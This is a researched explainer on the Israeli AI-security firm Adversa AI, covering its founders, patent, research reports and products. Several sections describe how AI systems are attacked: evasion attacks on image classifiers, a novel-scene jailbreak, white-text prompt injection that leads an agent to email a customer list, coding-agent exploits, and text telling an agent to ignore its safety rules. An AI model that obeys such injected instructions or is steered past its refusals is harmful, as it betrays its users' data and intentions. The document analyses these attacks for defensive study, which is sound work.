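# Adversa AI: its founders, founding and history

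## What is Adversa AI, and what had its founders done before?

Adversa AI is a small Israeli company that attacks artificial intelligence systems on behalf of their owners and sells protection against such attacks. *Adversa AI*, an entry in Startupim's start-up database, lists its founding year as 2021 and its address as Rothschild Boulevard in Tel Aviv. In 2021 Alex Polyakov was chief executive and Eugene Neelou was chief technology officer, but the company now names Polyakov and Daniel Rubinstein as its founders.

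Adversa AI's main product is a program that monitors coding agents, the AI tools that write and run software for a developer, such as Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Codex. It records each agent's actions, analyzes them as a sequence, and stops the ones that look dangerous, because steps that are harmless alone can do damage together. For example, a coding agent may have good reason to open a file of passwords or send data to a web address, but sending data after opening the file may be theft. The company also sells a service in which its staff try to break a customer's model or agent, then provide a list of weaknesses ranked by their effect on the business, along with documents for auditors. The company says it uses what its staff learn from these attacks in the monitoring program's rules, and the program comes with more than 300 of them.

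Some of the company's other claims are harder to assess. It says its team needs less than four hours to break any frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day). Where it gives this figure, it does not say which models the team broke or what counts as breaking one, which could be anything from getting a model to produce a single forbidden sentence to taking control of a whole system. The company also says the monitoring program stopped a real attack in the first week of its first live use, but it names neither the customer nor the attacker.

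### How people attack AI systems

Developers train a machine-learning model by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until most of its answers are right, instead of writing its rules by hand. A model that works very well can still fail on an input that a child would get right, and there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that cause such failures and of defences against them.

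The best-known of these is the evasion attack, a small change to an input that makes a model misread it. Adversa AI's *Success Pitchers*, a 2022 page on an interview with Polyakov, gives the usual example of a computer vision system that fails to recognise a stop sign. A car's camera might pass a photo of the sign to a classifier, a model that scores every possible label for a picture and picks the one with the highest score. The attacker looks for a change to the photo that raises the score of another label, such as "speed limit", above that of "stop", while a person still sees a stop sign.

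Let x be the photo as a list of pixel values and f(x) the label the classifier gives it. The attacker wants a change d that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε but makes f(x + d) differ from f(x). An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t has the harder task of making f(x + d) = t.

An attacker who can see inside the model can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the wrong label's score, then change every pixel slightly in that direction. A photo has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. An attacker without this access can't do that calculation and has to use a black-box attack. One method is to send the model many altered photos, check its answers, and keep the alterations that help. Another is to train a stand-in model on a similar task, find an altered photo that fools it, and try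 that photo on the target. This can work because models that have learned similar tasks often make similar mistakes.

Evasion happens after training, while other attacks target the training data or the model's contents. In a description of one of Polyakov's conference talks, Adversa AI lists poisoning, in which the attacker slips bad examples into the training data; model extraction, in which the attacker copies a model by querying it; and membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. In the same description, the company says that no "silver bullet" against these attacks exists or is likely to.

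Since 2022 most public attention has gone to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, like the model behind a chatbot. Their makers train them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to break its maker's rules. For instance, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to start a car without its key, but explain it in full when the user asks for a scene from a novel in which an old thief teaches a young one. The model learned to refuse from examples, and the request for a scene resembles the harmless requests in its training more than the harmful ones.

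In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Prompt injection does the most harm with an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarise a supplier's contract that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to email the customer list to an outside address. The model receives the worker's request and the contract as one stream of words, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. If the agent has access to the customer list and email, it may send the list.

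Companies can look for these weaknesses in advance by AI red teaming, which means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would. For the contract, a red team would write several hundred such documents, phrasing and hiding the order differently each time, and count how often the agent obeyed. Companies can also install runtime protection, software that watches a system while it works and blocks dangerous actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, describes two kinds of checks. An input guardrail examines what comes in and might catch the white sentence before the model read it. An output guardrail examines what is about to go out, including the agent's use of its tools, and would check whether a request for a summary justifies emailing a customer list.

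Neither check is reliable. The survey finds that input guardrails often stop harmless material and let harmful material through, because possible inputs vary too widely for one standard to cover them all. A stricter guardrail makes the agent less useful. A language model used as the guard generally catches more than a small model does, but it costs more and slows the agent down. A company that sells repeated testing has an obvious interest in the view that no cure exists, but the survey's findings on guardrails are consistent with that view.

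### Alex Polyakov

Before turning to AI, Polyakov worked on the security of business software, the large programs companies use to run their accounts, stock and payroll. *Alex Polyakov*, his 2021 introduction to a conference audience from the security conference series Hack In The Box (HITB), lists more than 18 years of experience, two books and talks at over 100 conferences in more than 30 countries. According to the biography published with his online course, *Securing Your AI and Machine Learning Systems*, he also found more than 200 software vulnerabilities and moved from enterprise applications and industrial systems to machine learning. Speakers and teachers commonly supply such biographies themselves, so these totals are probably Polyakov's own count.

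The course shows the change of subject most clearly. It taught people who already knew some Python to design security tests for image recognition systems, distinguish the categories of attack, and choose a defence. Its description calls it "almost certainly the first" public, hands-on online introduction to the field. The HITB biography describes it as the first of its kind, without that qualification. Polyakov had also worked on the subject as an inventor. In September 2019, under the spelling Aleksandr Poliakov, he applied for the patent that became *Combination of protection measures for artificial intelligence applications against artificial intelligence attacks* (2022).

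On its current website, Adversa AI credits Polyakov with twenty years in offensive security, which means finding weaknesses by attacking, and with having led teams of more than 100 people. It also says he co-founded an application security software vendor that won more than 40 awards and three mentions from Gartner, the market research firm. The company doesn't name the vendor, so readers can't look up the awards. The same biography's claim that Polyakov "co-invented the SSRF vulnerability class" is much easier to check.

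SSRF stands for server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The name follows an older one, cross-site request forgery. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin, starts with that older attack, in which a malicious website gets a visitor's browser to send a request the visitor never intended.

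The attack exploits link previews. When someone posts a link on a social network, the company's server fetches the linked page to show a preview. A user can instead enter the address of a machine inside the company that a firewall hides from the internet. The user can't reach that machine directly, but the server can because it is behind the firewall, and the machine responds as it would to a request from any other machine inside the company. Depending on how the programmers built the preview, the user may be able to read the reply, learn only that the machine exists, or send it commands.

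A version of this was public by early 2008. At ShmooCon, an American hacker convention, Deral Heiland gave a talk about web portals, which gather information from many systems onto one page. *Web Portals, Gateway To Information Or A Hole In Our Perimeter Defenses* (Heiland, 2008) proposed querying resources behind a firewall by tunnelling requests through the portal. The summary of the talk does not use the term server-side request forgery, but the mechanism is the same, since an outsider gets a trusted machine to fetch the resource.

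Polyakov's contribution came four years later, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 26 July 2012. In the summary in Black Hat's *SSRF vs. Business Critical Applications* (2012), the speakers wrote that the attack "was discussed in 2008" with little theory and few practical examples, and that they had decided to change this. They chose the business software of the German company SAP as their test case because several known weaknesses in SAP systems had not been fixed at the root. The remedy had been to block the dangerous commands when they came from outside, but commands from the machine itself still went through. An attacker who could make the server send commands to itself could therefore exploit the old weaknesses again.

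The speakers' most powerful method used XML, a text format in which business programs exchange data. An XML document can contain a reference to something stored elsewhere, and a poorly secured program will fetch it. Security researchers call this flaw XXE, for XML external entity. It was already known as a way to read files from a server. In the 2012 talk, the speakers showed that the reference could also make the server send packets chosen by the attacker to other machines, a technique they named XXE tunnelling.

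Dark Reading's *Hiding SAP Attacks In Plain Sight* (2012), a trade press report on the talk, describes how Polyakov demonstrated the attack on stage. He had found a forgotten test service in SAP's software that required no password and answered requests with jokes from the Dilbert comic strip. He combined it with the XML flaw to take full control of a protected system with a single request from the internet. SAP had already repaired the flaw, and Polyakov's team released XXEScanner, a tool companies could use to look for SAP systems vulnerable to such attacks. Dark Reading called this the first demonstration of SSRF against business-critical software such as SAP's. It also said that SSRF itself had "been around for a while" and was first publicly described at ShmooCon 2008.

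Other specialists divided the credit in the same way. In *SSRF pwns*, a set of conference slides, Golovko and Vorontsov list Heiland first, in 2008, then their own laboratory, and then Polyakov and a colleague, D. Chastukhin, for the attack on SAP in 2012. They say their laboratory combined SSRF with XXE at the end of 2011, some months before the Black Hat talk, though they have a stake in that date. Polyakov is also not the only person with a claim to the invention. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ivan Novikov*, a short profile of the head of the security firm Wallarm, describes Novikov as an inventor of the "SSRF exploit class".

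The company's wording still has some justification, because identifying a class of vulnerability involves working out what different attacks have in common. In *Uses and Abuses of Server-Side Requests*, an academic study of 68 web applications, Pellegrino, Catakoglu and colleagues credit Polyakov and his co-workers with the "initial threat model" for SSRF, a description of who attacks whom and how. In that model, the attacker uses a server to reach machines behind the firewall or makes it return its own files. Pellegrino and colleagues report that non-academic writing on SSRF had followed this model exclusively, which suggests it was influential.

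They also find it incomplete because it leaves out attacks on ordinary users, such as someone who trusts a well-known site and is served a malicious page that the site has fetched from elsewhere. It also leaves out most attacks on the server itself, such as feeding it a file that takes so much work to process that the server stops working. Using a wider model and their own scanner, Pellegrino and colleagues found weaknesses in more than 50 of the 68 applications.

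"Co-invented" is therefore an overstatement. The idea was four years old when Polyakov took it up, and his own team said so at the time. He and his colleagues gave it a general description, extended it through XML, and showed that it could bring down software that large companies depend on. Their research was solid, and others built on it.

It also closely resembles the problem the company is now paid to solve. The server in the SAP attack had privileges the attacker lacked, and it acted on an address in an untrusted document. An AI agent that obeys a sentence hidden in a contract fails in the same way, but exposes its user's mailbox instead of the internal network. The defences differ, because an engineer can give a server a fixed list of permitted addresses, but nobody can write such a list for English sentences. Still, someone who had spent years on attacks like the SAP one would have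 recognised the problem in AI agents.

### Eugene Neelou

Much less public information is available about Neelou's earlier career. HITB's *Eugene Neelou*, his biography for the 2021 conference, describes him as a product leader with a technical background who specialised in turning research into things a company can sell. It says that he had led work in AI, security, product development and customer support for more than 12 years, which would mean he started in about 2009, and that he had shaped the security programmes of more than 100 companies in over 30 countries.

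In December 2022 the SANS Institute, a large American provider of security training, named Eugene Neelou a researcher of the year. In its announcement of the award, Adversa AI (2022) credited him with turning nearly 30 research projects into products and giving more than 20 conference talks. Analytics Insight's 2023 profile, *Eugene Neelou CTO, Adversa AI*, describes him as having spoken at dozens of conferences and helped hundreds of companies. According to the profile, he had spent over a decade before Adversa building security products for businesses and managing research.

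None of the three accounts names an employer Neelou had before Adversa, a product he built, or any research he did in those years. They agree on the general outline, but very little in them can be checked the way Polyakov's claim about SSRF can be checked against the conference record. The outline fits the division of work in the young company, where Polyakov was the public speaker with a history of finding flaws and Neelou was responsible for research and development. It also fits Neelou's view of the field. In his remarks on the SANS award, he compared the security of AI systems to that of "software in the 90s" and called the comparison terrifying.

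## What did the company set out to do in 2021 and 2022?

The company made its public debut in 2021, but the work began earlier. On 12 September 2018, Polyakov filed a provisional US patent application for a way to find the best combination of defences for an AI model. A provisional application is a preliminary filing that reserves a date for an invention. He filed the full application a year later, and the patent office granted the patent on 15 March 2022.

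Polyakov and Neelou introduced the company on 21 April 2021 with a long report, *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*. On 3 May the company headed an issue of its news digest, *Towards trusted AI Week 17* (2021), with the words "Adversa entering the market". According to Israeli registry data reproduced by Startupim, the company was incorporated on 25 November 2021. By then the founders had also demonstrated an attack and appeared in the trade press. The registry data don't show what legal form, if any, the business had before incorporation.

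Adversa AI first stated its mission in the press release *Adversa releases Secure and Trusted AI report with exclusive retrospective, trends, predictions*. It wanted "to build trust in AI" by protecting AI systems from cyber threats, privacy issues and safety incidents. It described itself as a research and advisory firm, and offered services ranging from awareness training to running a customer's whole AI security programme. In a later interview that Adversa AI (2023) summarised, Polyakov traced the founding to people's growing reliance on AI and to AI's weaknesses, and said the company "was born first of all as AI Research lab".

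The founders also saw a market for AI security. In their report, they assign each decade a branch of security: networks in the 1990s, users' devices in the 2000s, applications in the 2010s and AI in the 2020s. Citing their own team's expert opinion, they forecast that companies would be spending $2 billion to $6 billion on AI security by 2025. Polyakov warned in the press release that public distrust could lead to "another AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those the field had been through before.

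### The patent

US patent 11,275,841 addresses the difficulty of choosing defences for an AI model. Poliakov, as he spelled his name on the application, estimated that there were over 100, most of them too weak against advanced attacks or suited only to particular systems. An owner can combine several, but some make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the number of possible combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

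The method has four steps. First, a program that the patent calls the protection engine describes the AI application: what data it handles, what task it performs, what kind of algorithm it uses and what an attacker would want from it. Second, it assesses the application's weaknesses by trying combinations of at least two defences against at least two attacks, on at least one dataset. Third, it picks the combination of defences to use, which according to the main claim should be the "most computationally efficient defenses". Fourth, it builds those defences into the model, and the owner runs the adjusted model.

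Most of the invention is about reducing the amount of testing in the second step. The engine skips attacks that don't suit the application, take too long or have an improved version it can run instead. As testing goes on, it drops the attacks that do the least damage, but keeps any that has ranked first in a round. It also keeps the datasets on which the attacks work best, to test the defences against the worst case. Then it tests only a sample of the remaining combinations and trains a small model on the results to predict the rest.

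An example with invented numbers shows how the prediction works. Suppose the owner of a road-sign classifier can use ordinary training or one of two hardened kinds, T1 and T2, and no filter or one of two photo filters, F1 and F2, which makes nine combinations. The engine attacks five of them in two ways and counts how many of 100 altered photos the model still classifies correctly. The count is 10 with no defence, 40 with T1 alone, 50 with T2 alone, 25 with F1 alone and 30 with F2 alone. T2 adds 40 and F2 adds 20, so a simple prediction for using both is 10 + 40 + 20 = 70, the highest score of the nine combinations.

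The engine tests that pair and gets only 55, because T2 and F2 stop many of the same attacks. It adds this result to its data and tries the next-best pair, T2 with F1, for which it predicts 10 + 40 + 15 = 65. The test also gives 65, so the engine accepts the pair after seven tests instead of nine. If 60 were good enough for the owner and T1 with F2 ran much faster, the wording of the claim would seem to favour T1 with F2.

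Poliakov's own example is larger and less convincing. It has 16 combinations of defences and three datasets, which makes 48 cases. The engine tests three and predicts the other 45. He writes that the sample should include every defence at least once, but his three cases leave out two of the six defences, so the engine would have no evidence about either. The scores are plainly placeholders, since they fall by exactly 0.1 from each attack to the next. The engine then picks the best score without considering cost. As a safeguard, it checks its choice with a real test and runs more tests if the prediction was off by more than a set margin, 1% by default. In the worst case it tests every case. The example explains the procedure but provides no evidence that it saves much work on a real system.

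Adversa AI now calls its patent the "World's first AI protection patent", which is wrong as stated because Google had an earlier one. *Adversarial training of neural networks*, a Google patent by Goodfellow and Szegedy, covers a way to harden a model by altering its training examples as an attacker would and training it on the results. Patent Leaderboard's list of Szegedy's Google patents, *Christian Szegedy*, dates the grant to 31 December 2019, more than two years before Adversa's. Adversarial training is also one of the two families of defence in Poliakov's example, so his method selects among techniques of the kind Google had patented.

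Google also filed before Polyakov, applying for *Systems and methods for improved adversarial training of machine-learned models* (Carbune and Deselaers, 2022) in January 2018, almost eight months before his provisional filing, although its patent was granted after his. Polyakov may have been the first to patent a method for choosing among combinations of defences, but the company claims much more than that in its slogan.

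### The 2021 report

To write *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, the founders' team collected papers on adversarial machine learning from arXiv, a repository where researchers post work before peer review. They left out papers on fairness and general reliability unless the papers involved a malicious attacker. They sorted each paper by whether it presented an attack, a defence, a survey or a tool, and recorded which applications, data and industries the attacks concerned.

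The press release gives the total as more than 2,000 papers. Adversa AI gives 1,932 in the report's method section, covering papers published from 2010 to 2019, and the yearly counts add up to that number. Those counts rise from 4 papers in 2010 to 56 in 2016 and 1,002 in 2019. The press release extends the period to "nowadays", so its higher figure may include papers from 2020.

Computer vision accounted for 65% of the attacked areas, data analysis for 18%, language for 13% and autonomous systems for 4%. Evasion made up 81% of the attacks. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so a company can't use them to estimate how likely a criminal is to attack its systems. The founders reasonably suggested that vision led because an altered picture is easy to make and makes a striking demonstration. They also warned that applications with fewer published attacks might be in more danger,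 because fewer people were working on defences for them.

The founders gave much less evidence of real attacks. They wrote that incidents were increasing, but gave only six examples and no count. Several involved no attacker, including a Tesla that failed to recognise a stopped van and an LG robot that stopped responding on stage. In Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*, which covered the report, Neelou acknowledged that the material came mostly from academia, but predicted that attacks on AI would become "as common as spam or ransomware". Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an outside researcher, told the same reporter that companies should look at a wider range of risks, of which his institute had listed 78.

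According to the press release, each of the 60 machine-learning models most commonly used in industry had at least one vulnerability. The report contains no test of 60 models, and its method section describes only collecting and sorting documents. The 60 may be a loose version of the nearest figure in the report, 58, which is the number of applications, such as face recognition and malware detection, that researchers had attacked in the literature. Two months later, Neelou made a weaker claim to the trade press, that the company had tested open-source models and online services and found most of them vulnerable.

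The company also published two different figures for the internet industry's share of attack research, 23% in the press release and 29% in a later post (June 2021) that cites the same report. The 29% figure is probably a mistake, because the report's table lists 23%, and the shares of its 11 industries add up to 100% with that number.

### Adversarial Octopus

Adversa AI's June post, *Face Recognition Attack Demo*, announced Adversarial Octopus, an attack on PimEyes, a search engine that takes a photo of a face and looks for other pictures of the same person online. Face recognition models turn each face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and treat two photos as showing the same person if their vectors are close together. To impersonate someone, an attacker has to alter a photo so that its vector moves close to that person's while people still see the original face.

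According to SecurityWeek's *Becoming Elon Musk*, the company used two photos of Polyakov. It uploaded an ordinary one to make sure PimEyes had his face in its database, and added noise to the other. A person looking at the second photo still saw Polyakov, but PimEyes identified him as Elon Musk.

The best independent evidence comes from Vice's *Hackers Fool Facial Recognition Into Thinking I'm Mark Zuckerberg*. The reporter sent the company a photo of himself, got back an altered version and uploaded it to PimEyes, which returned pictures of Zuckerberg. This shows that the company had not simply staged its own video, but the test used only one photo, which the company had prepared.

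The company said it built the attack without detailed knowledge of PimEyes's algorithms, by tuning the change on several stand-in models. A change that fools models of different designs is more likely to exploit a weakness the target shares than a quirk of one model.

In *LowKey* (2021), Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues measured how much it helps to tune changes to photos on several face recognition models at once. The changes were meant to stop models from finding the right person, so they counted how often that person still appeared among the 50 closest matches. With unaltered photos, this happened about 97% of the time. Changes tuned on one model cut the figure to 0.4% on that model, but only to 53% on one with a different design. Changes tuned on four models together cut it to between 2.4% and 4.2% on four other models. *FACESEC* (2021), another test of face recognition, also found that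 using several models helped in most cases, though the benefit depended heavily on the kind of change.

LowKey appeared in January 2021, five months before Octopus. Both tune a change to an image on several models and use blurring to make the change work better on other models. LowKey is a privacy tool that people apply to their photos before posting them, so that a surveillance system can't match those photos to new pictures of the same person. It can move the feature vector away from the original in any direction, whereas Octopus has to move it close to one particular person's, which is normally harder.

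Cherepanova and colleagues also tested LowKey on commercial services whose workings they didn't know. They protected the photos of 100 people and put them in a database with photos of many others. Amazon's service ranked the right person first for 93.7% of new photos without LowKey and 0.6% with it. The rate for Microsoft's service fell from 90.5% to 0.1%.

Adversa AI has published no comparable figures for Octopus. It didn't give a success rate or say how many photos it tried or how often PimEyes confused people in unaltered ones. Some successes may not be due to the alterations, since in *Adv-TGD* (2026), a study of impersonation that used 1,000 source photos, unaltered photos already passed for the target about 4% of the time on average. Adversa AI's press announcement (2021) called Octopus "transferable across all AI models" and much more accurate than similar methods, but a few successes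 against one named search engine can't support either claim.

Polyakov also overstated how new the attack was. He told Vice that other methods were "just hiding you, they're not changing you to somebody else". A year earlier, *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) had described volunteers who impersonated the actor Rowan Atkinson with a pattern of light projected onto their faces. They fooled a commercial system in 15 of 25 attempts, without knowledge of its inner workings. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) had shown that changes built on known models could fool commercial services too. Octopus was harder to spot than the light projections, because a person looking at the photo would notice nothing odd.

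Outside specialists thought the attack plausible but of limited use. Shawn Shan, who had helped create Fawkes, an earlier privacy tool similar to LowKey, told Vice that the attack seemed feasible against publicly available systems but might be harder against the best ones. He had seen no criminal use of such techniques, since there were easier ways to get past online identity checks. Biometric Update's *Black box ploy to fool face biometrics announced by AI security firm* noted that PimEyes compares a face with a huge collection and returns the nearest matches, while most identity checks compare it with a single photo of the person the user claims to be. Fooling PimEyes is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a bank's login.

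The company also said its approach could produce physical attacks, for example with patterned sunglasses, but it demonstrated none. According to Polyakov's patent, such attacks are difficult because a camera may smooth away small changes before the image reaches the model.

In June 2021 the company withheld its code and method, saying it first wanted to help the affected organisations protect themselves. This is normal practice in security research. Polyakov said publication would follow, and Neelou promised a white paper with technical details. The white paper doesn't seem to have appeared, and in September 2026 the company's page about the attack still didn't link to one.

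The demonstration would now be hard to check, even with the original files. *Ulixes* (2020), a study of another privacy tool, describes later research in which both Fawkes and LowKey stopped working once recognition models had improved. A photo tuned on 2021 models might fail against the current PimEyes for the same reason, even if it worked at the time.

### Advice to NIST

The founders also tried to influence public standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, was writing a voluntary framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI and asked for public comments. Neelou and Polyakov argued in *Adversa's Comments for the NIST AI RMF* that companies often mismanage these risks because they don't know about them. They wanted NIST to make awareness training for everyone involved in an AI project an explicit precondition of risk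 management.

They also found the vocabulary of trustworthy AI confusing, and proposed sorting nine qualities into three groups so that a company could see which of its teams should handle each. The "reliable" group, for how a system behaves in normal conditions, would include robustness, accountability and transparency. The "resilient" group, for how it behaves under attack, would include security, privacy and safety. The "responsible" group, for how well it respects social norms, would include fairness, ethics and sustainability. Finally, they asked NIST to treat risk management as continuous, from the first prototype to the maintenance of a running system.

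In 2022 Neelou sent more specific comments in *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft*. He asked for a separate entry on threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. His reason was that the draft dealt mainly with unintended risks and barely mentioned people who want to do harm. He also wanted fuller guidance on testing systems with realistic attacks, and a security lifecycle linked to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework.

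The point about deliberate attackers is good, but other advice served the company's interests more directly. Neelou recommended Adversa's own list of the top ten AI vulnerabilities as a baseline for testing, calling it "unbiased and science-based". Nine of the ten are in the same order as in the 2021 report, where the founders ranked attacks by how often they appeared in research papers. This ranking measures researchers' interest, but a tester also needs to know how much damage each attack can do.

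The proposals also matched the company's products. In a June 2022 announcement, Adversa AI (2022) listed three groups of products: training in AI risks, automated red teaming, and help hardening models against attack.

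## How did its work move from image recognition to chatbots and AI agents?

Adversa AI moved its tests from images to text in 2023 and to the actions of AI agents in 2025. Its business changed later, moving from advice to testing, and the company did not put runtime protection first until 2026.

### The 2023 jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by MoFo, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. Polyakov began attacking the model as soon as it came out. *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of a WIRED article by the security research site SoS-VO, says he needed only a couple of hours to get GPT-4 to make inappropriate remarks, write phishing emails and support violence.

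On 13 April the company announced what it called a "Universal LLM Jailbreak", a single prompt for many chatbots. The prompt worked on every chatbot the company tried, according to PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot*. SoS-VO lists GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Like Adversarial Octopus, the company's 2021 attack on face recognition, the prompt was meant to work across different models. But Bing ran on GPT-4, according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), so the four products used models from only three developers. Those developers have since replaced all of these models, so the result doesn't show how a current chatbot would respond.

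Adversa AI's examples included instructions for starting a car without its key. In its news digest *Towards Trusted AI Week 16*, the company conceded that such answers "may not seem critical" but said it wanted to show that anyone could manipulate a model's logic. It predicted that criminals would exploit the same weakness once businesses relied on these models for important decisions.

In the same digest, the company claimed the first GPT-4 jailbreak, published two hours after the model's release. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, Alex Albert, who ran a website that collected jailbreaks, also spoke of creating "the first jailbreak for GPT-4". If both dates are right, Adversa was ahead of Albert. But Fortune (2023) described a growing community of jailbreakers, including professors, tech workers and many anonymous Reddit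 users, and any of them could have succeeded earlier without announcing it.

### Selling tests and comparing chatbots

Adversa AI had offered automated red teaming since 2022, and it then built a version for language models. The product existed by July 2024, when a press release listed by Startupim called it the "Red Teaming Platform for LLM". *Adversa*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, gives the company's description of the product's three components. The first identifies which threats matter for a particular model, since a public chatbot and an internal office tool face different ones. The second checks the model for hundreds of known weaknesses. The third uses AI to look for new attacks, including ones that work only on the customer's installation.

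For an airline's chatbot, the second component might try jailbreaks published by others, while the third might search for wording that gets the chatbot to promise a refund the airline doesn't owe. The OECD doesn't vet the tools in its catalogue, and the entry contains no examples of customers using this one. Startupim still listed the company's product as a beta in June 2025, though start-ups don't always keep such entries up to date.

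The company also publicly compared commercial chatbots, which was both research and advertising. Adversa AI's *LLM Red Teaming*, published on 2 April 2024, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral, Grok, Llama and Gemini against three kinds of attack. Broadly, what it called linguistic attacks rely on wording, its programming attacks use code, and its adversarial attacks exploit the way a model represents text internally.

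In 2025, Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* compared seven reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They included DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi from China and OpenAI's o1 and o3. In the linguistic test, four of the seven answered a question about making a bomb. The testers picked a less familiar jailbreak because a developer might have trained its model to refuse a famous one without fixing the underlying weakness.

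A failed attack proves very little about whether a model is safe, although a successful one does prove that it has a weakness. Suppose 5% of the jailbreaks a skilled attacker might try would work on a model. If a tester picks three at random, the chance that all three fail is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the model will usually look safe. The three reasoning models that resisted the linguistic attack may have been vulnerable to other attacks.

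The attack a tester chooses can also reverse how models rank. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), an academic comparison, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on reasoning models and 45.5% of the time on other models. Yet the reasoning models did up to 32 percentage points worse on one kind of attack and 29.8 points better on another.

In May 2026, Adversa AI ran a much larger test, sending 24,956 attacks to 100 model configurations from 17 vendors, according to its *Resource Center*. With about 250 attacks per configuration, the model in the example would almost certainly fail at least once. But all of the attacks used one technique, which exploits a model's tendency to pick up patterns from examples in its prompt. The ranking therefore measures resistance to that technique, not safety in general.

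### Why agents raised the stakes

The 2023 jailbreaks produced text that a person still had to act on. Early prompt injections could be just as harmless. MIT Technology Review reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, put white text on his web page asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. GPT-4 later wrote a biography of him stating that, unfortunately, he had won no awards "for his work with cows".

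An agent that obeys such a sentence can do much more than alter a biography. IBM describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, contact with untrusted material and a way to communicate with the outside world. Each is useful, but an attacker needs all three to steal data. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted material, and the agent follows it by sending the private data out.

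Coding agents often have all three. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that these agents inherit the developer's privileges, load files and add-ons written by strangers, and can act with little or no human review.

Adversa AI's publications followed this change. In July 2025 it released a collection of AI security incidents, and in September it ranked 25 weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. By January 2026 it was calling itself "the global leader in Agentic AI Security and Continuous AI Red Teaming". This is the company's own claim, but it shows that agents had become its main subject while testing was still its main business.

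The company then found weaknesses in widely used coding agents. *TrustFall*, its May 2026 report, showed that a malicious project could run code on a developer's machine after the developer accepted a routine request to trust the project's folder. The report covered Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Another of the company's attacks, SymJack, relied on developers approving a step that looked harmless. The company tested the attack on five major agents, and SecurityWeek commented that the agents had no bug in the usual sense, since they were following instructions.

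A demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team independently supports the general concern. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how a project that looked clean could expose a developer's credentials through Claude Code.

### SecureClaw

Adversa AI's first widely reported protection tool for agents was a free one for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, and it became very popular the following January. OpenClaw can use its owner's files, email, calendar, web browser and messaging apps, so a successful prompt injection can reach most of the owner's data and accounts.

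Adversa AI released SecureClaw on 15 February 2026. According to Startupim, the company raised $10 million that month. The tool has two parts. The first is a plugin, ordinary code that looks for unsafe settings, such as a connection open to the internet or a private folder that other programs can read, and can repair some of them. The second is a "skill", a short set of written rules that the model reads along with its other input. Under these rules, the agent should reject suspicious instructions and ask its owner before doing anything risky.

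Polyakov explained the combination of written rules and a plugin in Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026). Written rules are just text to a model, so an attacker can add text instructing it to ignore them, but no text can make the plugin reopen a connection. He kept the rules to about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) because models lose track of instructions in long prompts and extra tokens cost the user money.

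The plugin can close an open connection, but if the owner allows the agent to send email, safe settings won't stop it from sending an email it shouldn't. To prevent that, SecureClaw relies largely on its written rules, which an attacker can persuade the agent to ignore. Polyakov said at the release that the protection "isn't perfect", and Adversa AI's product page, *SecureClaw Security Plugin for OpenClaw v2.0*, describes prompt injection as unsolved across the industry.

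Adversa AI was less careful about the tool's popularity. In an April 2026 press release, Adversa AI (2026) called SecureClaw "one of the most widely adopted open-source security frameworks for AI agents". Beam's *adversa-ai/secureclaw*, a profile from around May, shows 341 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and two contributors. ClawSec, a rival tool for OpenClaw, had 884 stars in April, according to Ecosyste.ms' *prompt-security/clawsec*. These counts don't support the company's claim, but they also can't settle how many people use either tool, because stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations.

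### Judging a chain of actions

In that April press release, the company still described its business as finding weaknesses "before deployment". By November 2026 its main product was the monitoring program for coding agents, and red teaming had become a separate service.

The program looks at actions together because two actions that are each allowed can cause a problem in combination. For example, a family might use an agent to help organise a surprise party for Maya. The agent is allowed to read the party plan and to post in the family chat, which Maya also reads. A guard that checks one action at a time will allow both, but if the agent reads the plan and then posts a summary of the week's events, Maya will find out about the party. To prevent this, the guard has to track what the agent has read and check who will see the message.

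Adversa AI's *Coding Agent Security Platform* describes a program that links an agent's actions in a graph and updates a risk score as the chain grows. When the score passes a limit the customer sets, the program blocks the next step. The company doesn't give its formula, but a simple version might assign two points to reading the plan and two to posting in the chat, with a limit of three. The program would then allow either action alone but block the second if the agent tried both. A good score would also depend on the order, because a post made before the agent opened the plan can't reveal what it says.

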